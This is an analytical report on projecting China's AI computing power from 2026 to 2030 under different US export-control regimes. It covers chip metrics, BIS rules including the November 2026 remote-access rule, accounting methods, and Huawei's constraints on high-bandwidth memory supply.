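# Projections of China's AI computing power under different US export controls, 2026 to 2030

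## What is being forecast, and the export rules that could change it

China's AI computing power is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that Chinese firms use to train and run AI models. The United States has used export controls to limit it since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which cover finished chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make both. Forecasters estimate how much computing power China will have in each year to 2030 and how far it will trail the United States. Their results depend on what they assume about US policy. In January 2026 BIS created a way to sell China a much more powerful Nvidia chip than before, and in November it moved to stop Chinese firms from renting such chips abroad.

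### The chip and the unit of measurement

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculations, using data supplied by stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Each stack consists of memory dies bonded on top of one another. The logic die and HBM sit on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, with thousands of fine copper connections. Joining these parts is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. A single logic die can be only about 850 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in computing, so designers who want more speed put several logic dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

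A shortage of any one part limits how many chips can be finished, and the parts can come from different countries. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and HBM from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a teardown. Much of the production counted as Chinese in statistics has therefore depended on foreign components.

Forecasters measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips, because chips differ so much in speed. A chip's H100e is its peak processing speed divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 and Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips, a ratio of about four to one. In computing power, the ratio is roughly 25 to one.

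Peak speed has two common definitions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset of worldwide shipments, uses the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. The group's work on Huawei uses total processing performance (TPP), which also appears in US export rules. Epoch AI defines TPP as peak operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers involved; the rules count the operations in trillions. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, for a TPP of 8,000, so it equals half an H100e under either definition. The two definitions give different results for Nvidia's B300, which is fastest in 4-bit arithmetic. Its 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second give a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100e, while a count of 8-bit operations gives well under 3 H100e. Two forecasts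 can therefore disagree about the US lead even if they make the same assumptions about China.

The H100-equivalent is a measure on paper, and it leaves out three things that matter in use.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data move between a chip's memory and its compute units. A model generating text has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so slow memory leaves the compute units idle. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as a memory-heavy version of the H100 (IFP). The H200 runs models faster than the H100 but still counts as exactly one H100e. This distortion has grown with time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that computing speed at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. In November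 2026 Epoch AI published an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. By that index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone.

Networking matters because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which must wait for one another's results. Huawei does comparatively well at this, as its CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascend chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. But Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI judges that Ascend chips probably deliver less computing power in practice than their H100-equivalent figures.

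### Stock, additions and access

The stock is all the working chips that a country holds at a given date, and additions are the chips it gains over a period. Additions can fall sharply in one year while the stock barely changes, since older chips keep working. The compute gap, US compute divided by Chinese compute, can compare either quantity, which is partly why published figures differ so much. IFP compared additions in its report on the B30A, a half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, projects that the gap will reach 12 in 2027 under strict enforcement. Rhodium divides the whole installed base in the United States by all the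 compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located.

The other distinction is between owned and accessible compute. Owned compute means chips inside China, whether Chinese firms made them, imported them legally or smuggled them in. Accessible compute also includes chips in other countries that Chinese firms use over a network. For example, an Nvidia server in Malaysia that trains a model for Alibaba is part of China's accessible compute but not its owned compute. A rule on remote access can therefore reduce the compute Chinese firms use without removing any chips from China.

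### Four channels, and the rule that acts on each

Chinese firms obtain compute through domestic production, licensed purchases, smuggling and rental abroad.

Domestic production depends on SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced processors, and CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit what both can manufacture, and controls on HBM stop Huawei from importing Korean memory to make up for the shortage of Chinese memory. A third set of rules covers foreign foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. These rules exist because Huawei, which has been under a strict US export ban since 2020, obtained chips from TSMC through another company. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China, reported in 2026 that TSMC made nearly three million logic dies for the Chinese designer Sophgo, which passed them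 to Huawei.

Licensed purchases depend on the performance thresholds that determine which chips need a US licence, and on whether BIS grants one. Smuggling evades the licence requirement, so it depends on enforcement and on the licence rules for countries the chips pass through. Rental abroad had no rule of its own until November 2026, and until then a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Singapore that it could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

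The channels also affect one another. The Select Committee describes smuggling as what Chinese buyers turn to when they cannot get enough compute through lawful sales and foundry access. A forecaster who assumes one channel closes and holds the others fixed will probably overstate the effect on China's computing power.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export chips to China if the chips exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. The rule also restricted equipment for advanced chipmaking. In response, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly unchanged computing speed, and legally sold them to China for about a year.

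The October 2023 rule, in force from 17 November, ended this. BIS dropped the limit on links and set the threshold at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their size. The H100 and H200 have almost ten times the lower figure and more than three times the higher one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* records that BIS also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in restricted countries, wherever they take delivery. It became unclear in 2025 whether this extension still applied, but BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that it did, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs a licence just as its parent does. The requirement covered only the delivery of chips, however, so a company headquartered in Malaysia could still buy them and rent them out.

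BIS added controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, setting the limit low enough to cover every type then in production. The same package restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment. Huawei had stockpiled Samsung memory before the controls, and in Epoch AI's model it is still using that stockpile in 2026, two years later. Stockpiles can therefore delay a rule's effect in a forecast by years.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued two more rules. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule made foundries presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have grounds to think otherwise. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop that rule, and BIS never enforced it.

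Policy on sales then reversed several times. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-strength chip.

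BIS put that decision into a rule on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications for such chips case by case instead of under a presumption of denial. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant to list remote users with ties to China and seven other places. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also reports a 25% tariff and a cap on volume at 50% of sales of the same product to US customers. Blackwell chips remained off limits. Even so, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing the H200 in place of the H20 cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

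The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would apply the restrictions on blacklisted companies to the subsidiaries they own. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) stated that the newest rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is not the usual process. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect immediately and the public can comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

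Its main provision covers the rental of computing power. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see, because it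 considers them a smaller threat to national security.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP across all linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or some 220 of the newer B300s. A start-up that rents a few hundred H100s is unaffected, but the tens of thousands of chips needed for a frontier model far exceed the threshold.

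Two features of the rule make its effect hard to forecast. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could do anything from refusing nearly all of them to approving them routinely. The rule also covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thinks BIS's assertions in the rule about the status of earlier rental arrangements are legally contestable.

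The second provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

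The third provision narrows access to foreign foundries. Under the 2025 rule, a Chinese designer without BIS approval could still order chips made on 16 and 14 nm processes if the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or somewhat more if it contained no HBM. The Select Committee had warned that a chip just inside these limits could still exceed the performance threshold. BIS has now removed some of these routes for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. The immediate effect seems to have gone well beyond AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

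Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Pending bills and three policy regimes

An administration can withdraw a rule it issued by decree, and several members of Congress want controls that are harder to undo. Nanos and colleagues describe two bills as still pending in early December 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22, would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access as it controls exports. The MATCH Act would extend equipment controls to all of China and to the servicing of machines already there. The Select Committee has also called for three other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would tighten licensing of AI chips for countries of concern, the SCALE Act would tie export limits to what China can make for itself, and the Chip Security Act is aimed at diversion. Bills that do not pass before this Congress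 ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Forecasts use many names for their policy assumptions. Three regimes cover most of them.

| Channel | Tighter controls | Rules as they stand (5 December 2026) | Licensed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | Countrywide limits on key chipmaking tools and their servicing; HBM controls continue | Tool limits that vary by machine and factory; HBM controls; narrower access to foreign foundries | Same as the rules as they stand |
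| Licensed purchases | No licences for the H200 or anything faster | Case-by-case licences for the H200, under a volume cap; no Blackwell chips | Large volumes of H200s, or a newer chip such as the B30A |
| Smuggling | Illegal, with much stronger enforcement | Illegal; licences required for five diversion-risk countries | Same as the rules as they stand |
| Rental abroad | BIS refuses most licences above the threshold | Licence required above 12,000,000 TPP, case by case | BIS approves rental widely |

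Few forecasts match a single column of the table in every row. Rhodium's strict scenario combines enforcement against rental and smuggling with an end to H200 licences. Its looser "transactional" scenario channels Chinese demand to the big US cloud companies, so it is closer to licensed rental than to licensed sales. The meaning of "current policy" also depends on when a forecast was made. It included no H200 sales in 2025 but included H200 licences by mid-2026, with rental unrestricted in both cases. Neither version describes the rules in force since 19 November.

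## How a projection is calculated: starting stock, yearly additions and the world total

A projection starts with the chips that China holds now and updates the total year by year. In H100e, the sum for owned compute is:

*owned stock next year = owned stock this year − retired chips + domestic output + licensed imports + smuggled chips*

Accessible compute adds the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad:

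*accessible compute = owned stock + rented chips*

Rentals are counted separately because they do not accumulate from year to year. A chip bought in 2026 is still in the stock in 2027, but a rented chip stops counting when the contract ends or a government forbids the rental.

Suppose China owns 2 million H100e at the start of a year (all figures in this example are invented). Over the year it retires 0.1 million, makes 1 million, imports 0.6 million under licence and smuggles in 0.5 million. It then owns 4 million, and if its firms also rent 1 million abroad, they have access to 5 million. Without the licensed imports, the owned stock would be 15% smaller. Without the rentals, accessible compute would be 20% smaller, but the owned stock would not change. Both results assume that buyers do not make up the loss through another channel.

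### What goes into each term

Forecasters often ignore chip retirements. Epoch AI does not subtract them from its worldwide totals, although its *Methodology* puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. Rapid growth keeps the error small. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for 84% of all chips ever delivered. The error could be larger for China under tight controls. If China's additions stopped growing and each chip lasted four years, retirements would equal additions after four years and the stock would stop rising.

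Analysts calculate domestic output by estimating the number of chips and converting it to H100e. Their chip estimates vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected that Huawei would make 152,000 Ascend 910Bs and 653,000 of the faster 910Cs in 2025, while the broker Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 Ascend chips in total, possibly because it left out chips with foreign components. Epoch AI estimated about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, which it converts to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000.

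Timing causes further errors. An expanding factory has less capacity earlier in the year than at the end, and a memory wafer started in September will not be part of a finished chip until the following year. Epoch AI's model of Huawei accounts for both by treating forecasts of memory capacity as year-end rates and allowing five months from wafer to finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters. Finished chips may also sit in a warehouse. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, produced about 9% more chips in 2025 than it sold.

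Licensed imports are easier to estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The servers must then reach their final owner, and installation can take weeks or months more. Chips sold in the autumn therefore count towards that year's additions even if they are not used until the next year.

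The world total already includes smuggled chips, because they are part of Nvidia's sales. A forecaster who adds them to China's stock has to subtract them from the stock of the country that first imported them. Chips that Huawei makes with smuggled memory belong under domestic output, and counting the memory again under smuggling would inflate the total.

Forecasters can make a similar mistake with rented chips. When an AI developer uses a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company, which is correct for a table of owners. But a forecaster who adds an estimate of Chinese rentals to such a table counts the same chips twice, under both their American owner and their Chinese user.

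### Estimates of the starting stock

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, added up every channel in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the first half of 2026. It estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That total includes remote access, and chips inside China account for about 1.8 million of it.

| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
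|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimated legal purchases and Chinese-designed chips from company reports and Epoch AI's sales estimates. It had much less evidence about smuggling in 2025 and about remote access, so it ran Monte Carlo simulations. These assign a range of plausible values to each unknown, draw from the ranges at random many thousands of times, and produce a spread of results. The remote access simulation includes a multiplier for data centres that nobody has yet linked to Chinese users.

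The low end of ChinaTalk's overall range matches the sum of the four channels' low ends, and the high end matches the sum of their high ends. For China to have only 1.8 million H100e, all four channels would have to be near their low ends at once. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, that is unlikely, and the true 90% range is narrower than ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk also did not subtract chips that have stopped working, so its central estimate may be somewhat high.

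In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated China's computing stock from demand. By his estimate, chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar services keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e. Training takes another 128,000, assuming that training clusters work four months a year, which brings the minimum to 558,000. Corvino then divided this by 20% to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet switched on, and also reached 2.8 million.

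Corvino did not know the supply figure beforehand, but the match lends it little support, because the answer would be 5.6 million at 10% instead of 20%, and 1.9 million at 30%. The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, yet the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs. By Corvino's figures, only about 271,000 H100e are in use at an average moment, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million.

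Other published figures differ from ChinaTalk's mostly in scope. Epoch AI's table of owners leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and credits rented chips to the cloud companies. Under those rules, ChinaTalk's total would fall by more than half, to about 1.36 million H100e. Epoch AI also tracks only the larger chip designers, so it omits about 160,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba, Baidu and smaller Chinese firms. Counts of individual sites are narrower still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems that together held only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a sample like this understates countries whose companies disclose less.

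Dates also matter, because the totals grow quickly and analysts revise them. At one doubling every nine months, a total grows by about 60% in six months, so dividing a mid-year Chinese figure by a year-end world figure understates China's share. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024. Epoch AI, which published their article, now estimates that Huawei made about 400,000, plus 50,000 910Cs.

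An estimate of computing power can differ by a factor of two depending on whether it counts 16-bit or 8-bit operations. A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). This equals 1.6 million H100e if the speech referred to 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it referred to 8-bit operations.

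### The world total

China's share also depends on how much compute everyone else has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e. By the time of ChinaTalk's count, Epoch AI's figure was 20 million. On that basis, Chinese firms had access to about 14% of the world's AI compute and owned about 9%.

Epoch AI publishes separate growth rates for the stock of computing power and for additions to it. The stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 29 October 2026. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers, sales grew roughly sixfold. The stock's average growth rate includes that surge, so it is a poor guide to the years ahead. If additions keep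 growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions are slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

Epoch AI separately projects that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, slightly more than doubling its output each year. The 2026 figure exceeds Epoch AI's earlier world total of 20 million H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 0.88 million H100e in 2026.

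Epoch AI bases its Nvidia projection on forecasts of how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the world will produce. It assumes that Nvidia buys 52% of that memory in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028, then works out how many chips this can supply. The 2028 result is sensitive to the amount of memory in each Rubin Ultra, the chip that Epoch AI expects to make up most of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB per chip, while reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. At 1 TB per chip, the same memory supply would be enough for only a quarter as many chips.

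Nvidia's output gives a rough idea of the world total, because its chips account for more than 60% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. If that share holds for new chips, the world will add at most about 38 million H100e in 2026, and the stock will grow from some 20 million to nearly 60 million. To keep a 14% share of that stock, Chinese firms would need access to about 8 million H100e at the end of 2026. That is more than 5 million above ChinaTalk's estimate, and Huawei's expected output would cover about a sixth of the difference.

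China's stock can therefore grow quickly while its share falls. In the invented example above, China's owned stock doubles in a year from 2 million to 4 million H100e. If the world stock grows 2.5-fold in that year, from 20 million to 50 million, China's share falls from 10% to 8%. If both growth rates continued for a second year, China would have 8 million out of 125 million, or 6.4%. To keep its 10% in the first year, China would need a net gain of 3 million instead of 2 million. In general, a country keeps its share of the stock only if it gets the same share of each year's net additions.

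Export controls can be working well even if China's computing power has doubled. China could also have enough computing power to train powerful models while its share of the world total falls.

### Converting a compute gap into a world share

Some forecasts give China's share of world compute, and others give the compute gap. One can be calculated from the other. Let *r* be the gap, and let *w* be the fraction of world compute that all other countries hold. The United States and China then hold the remaining fraction, 1 − *w*. US compute is *r* times Chinese compute, so the two together are 1 + *r* times Chinese compute. Therefore:

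*China's share = (1 − w) / (1 + r)*

| Compute gap (*r*) | Share if others hold nothing | Share if others hold 10% | Share if others hold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| 12 | 7.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 31 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the gap. Narrowing it from 12 to 5 more than doubles China's share, while raising *w* from 10% to 20% lowers the share by only a ninth. Errors in *w* therefore matter less, though it is hard to measure because Epoch AI does not break down ownership by the location of the chips, and American cloud companies own many data centres abroad. A forecaster has to decide whether an American company's chips in Malaysia belong to the United States or to the rest of the world, and then use the same rule for both *r* and *w*.

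A share calculated from a gap covers only what the gap compares. The Institute for Progress's gap of 31 for 2026 compares one year's additions, so it gives China's share of the compute added that year, not of the total stock. A ratio between two companies does not give a national share. The 25-to-one ratio between Nvidia and Huawei, for example, leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips on the US side and imported chips on the Chinese side.

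The formula also fails when both sides include the same rented chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which American companies own 75, Chinese companies own 8 and others own 17. Chinese companies rent 5 of the American units, so they have access to 13% of the world's compute. If a forecaster adds those 5 units to China's total without subtracting them from the American total, the gap is 75 to 13, or 5.8, and the formula gives China a share of 12.3%, which is too low. The forecaster can get the correct 13% by either subtracting the rented units from the American total or adding the fraction counted twice, here 0.05, to the formula's numerator.

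Rhodium Group's gap of 12 for 2027 includes chips that Chinese firms rent in Virginia on both sides of the comparison, because Rhodium counts US compute by location and Chinese compute by user. It counts chips they rent in Malaysia only on the Chinese side, but these would be counted twice if *w* included all compute located in Malaysia. In the example, the double count changes China's share by less than one percentage point, while counting accessible rather than owned compute raises it from 8% to 13%.

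### How the choice of unit changes the result

AI chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, such as 16, 8 or 4 bits (called FP16, FP8 and FP4 in floating-point form). Longer numbers are more precise, but shorter ones allow more operations per second. On many chips, halving the length doubles the speed, so the speed ratio between two such chips is about the same in every format. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed in its sales data because leading developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models.

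Newer Nvidia chips do not follow the pattern because they are disproportionately fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The table compares several chips with the H100, using figures from Blablová and Rahman and from Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory.

| Chip | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 (16-bit) | 0.97 |
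| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 (8-bit) | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 (8-bit) | 1.2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 (16-bit); 3.4 (4-bit, by total processing performance) | 2.4 |

A B300 has almost seven times the computing power of a 950DT at 4-bit precision, but only twice the memory bandwidth. Computing power matters more for training and for reading long prompts, while bandwidth matters more for generating text. The 4-bit ratio is relevant only to developers whose models work well at such low precision.

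Epoch AI's projection of Nvidia's output is somewhat unclear about how it converts chips to H100e. The main text describes a conversion based on total processing performance, but a footnote describes dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's. The choice could change the estimate considerably for a year in which Nvidia mainly sells B300s.

Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of peak speed greatly changes the estimate of China's existing stock, because the H20 makes up so much of it. The H20 is a weakened chip that calculates slowly but has high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. It also says the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the compute inside China would rise from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million H100e. The world total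 would also rise, so China's share would grow by a smaller proportion.

The unit also affects how quickly Huawei appears to be catching up. Counting only Ascend chips with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI projects that the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's will fall from nearly 200 in 2026 to about 100 in 2028 when measured by computing speed, and from 71 to 32 when measured by memory bandwidth.

Actual performance can differ from both measures. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, compared with 76% on paper. Applying this discount to every Ascend chip would lower a forecast of China's domestic output by about a fifth without changing the number of chips.

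## Memory supply: the present limit on Chinese chip production, and what a breakthrough would add

Huawei can obtain more logic dies than it has memory for, so the supply of HBM determines how many Ascend chips it can finish. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, estimated that China would have enough logic capacity for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but enough Chinese memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. Beijing also seemed to see memory as the bottleneck, since in trade talks in 2025 it asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but not to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines.

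### The foreign stockpile

The HBM controls of 2 December 2024 did not require full compliance until 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates and 11.4 million altogether. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimates that, at the start of 2026, enough of this stockpile remained for Huawei to make 430,000 more 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, which is 166 million GB at 16 GB per stack. In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Epoch AI also assumes that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, which wastes their memory, so this production used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled into China during 2025 replaced some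 of the stockpile that Huawei would otherwise have used, leaving enough for another 150,000.

The estimate of 280,000 depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei's share of the stacks is 80%. It would be 150,000 at 70% and 410,000 at 90%.

Huawei cannot readily use its stockpiled memory in its new chips, because most of it is HBM2E, a generation older than HBM3. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with fast memory, holds four stacks of at least 24 GB each and needs memory at least as fast as HBM3. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to use up the stockpile on 910Cs in 2026.

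### From Chinese wafers to finished chips

After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM unless it smuggles more or designs chips that do without it. Besides CXMT, a smaller company called XMC is starting to make HBM. Epoch AI's model of their output amounts to this:

*finished chips = HBM wafers × usable stacks per wafer × Huawei's share ÷ stacks per chip*

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025 (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). It expects 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. With Epoch AI's five-month lag, only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 can become part of chips finished in 2026. If CXMT expands steadily between those year-end figures, that is about 105,000 wafers. Applying the end-of-2026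 rate to the whole year would give 360,000.

The lag is uncertain. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, but that estimate is for the processor, not the memory. If the memory also took eight months, the wafers available would fall by about 40% for 2026 chips but only about 15% for 2028 chips.

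Most of the memory on each wafer never reaches a chip. A stack fails if one of its dies is bad, and dies can crack or warp during stacking. For HBM3 stacks eight dies high, Wang and colleagues model a yield of 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking and packaging, or about 25% overall. They expect lower yields for stacks of twelve.

Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it goes to Huawei. Huawei would then have enough memory in 2026 for about 240,000 950DTs in a 96 GB version, or 120,000 H100e. Each wafer allotted to Huawei provides enough memory for fewer than three finished chips.

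SemiAnalysis's older forecast is close to Epoch AI's estimate when both are converted to gigabytes. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks in 2026, or 32 million GB at the 910C's 16 GB per stack. Three quarters of that is 24 million GB, compared with 23 million GB in Epoch AI's 240,000 chips. SemiAnalysis supplied the wafer figures for both, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

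### The 2026 estimate by source of memory

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, is far more than Chinese HBM could support. The table breaks the estimate down by source of memory. The last two columns use the chip ratings from the previous section, which differ slightly from Epoch AI's, so the total in H100e is slightly lower.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Computing power (H100e) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
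|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 375,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 | 417,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | 288,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 862,000 | 1,161,000 |

Foreign HBM accounts for more than two fifths of the computing power and Chinese HBM for about a seventh.

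The top of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei's output is 6% of the bottom of its interval for Nvidia's. The bottom of Nvidia's range is below its median of 23 million H100e, so the top of Huawei's range must be below about 1.4 million.

The median may be somewhat high. Half of the 1.5 million, the 750,000 950PRs, is a reported production target rather than a result of the memory model. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also look doubtful. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the supplier of the HBM it ships. If Huawei finished none of those 240,000 chips in 2026, its output would be about 760,000 H100e.

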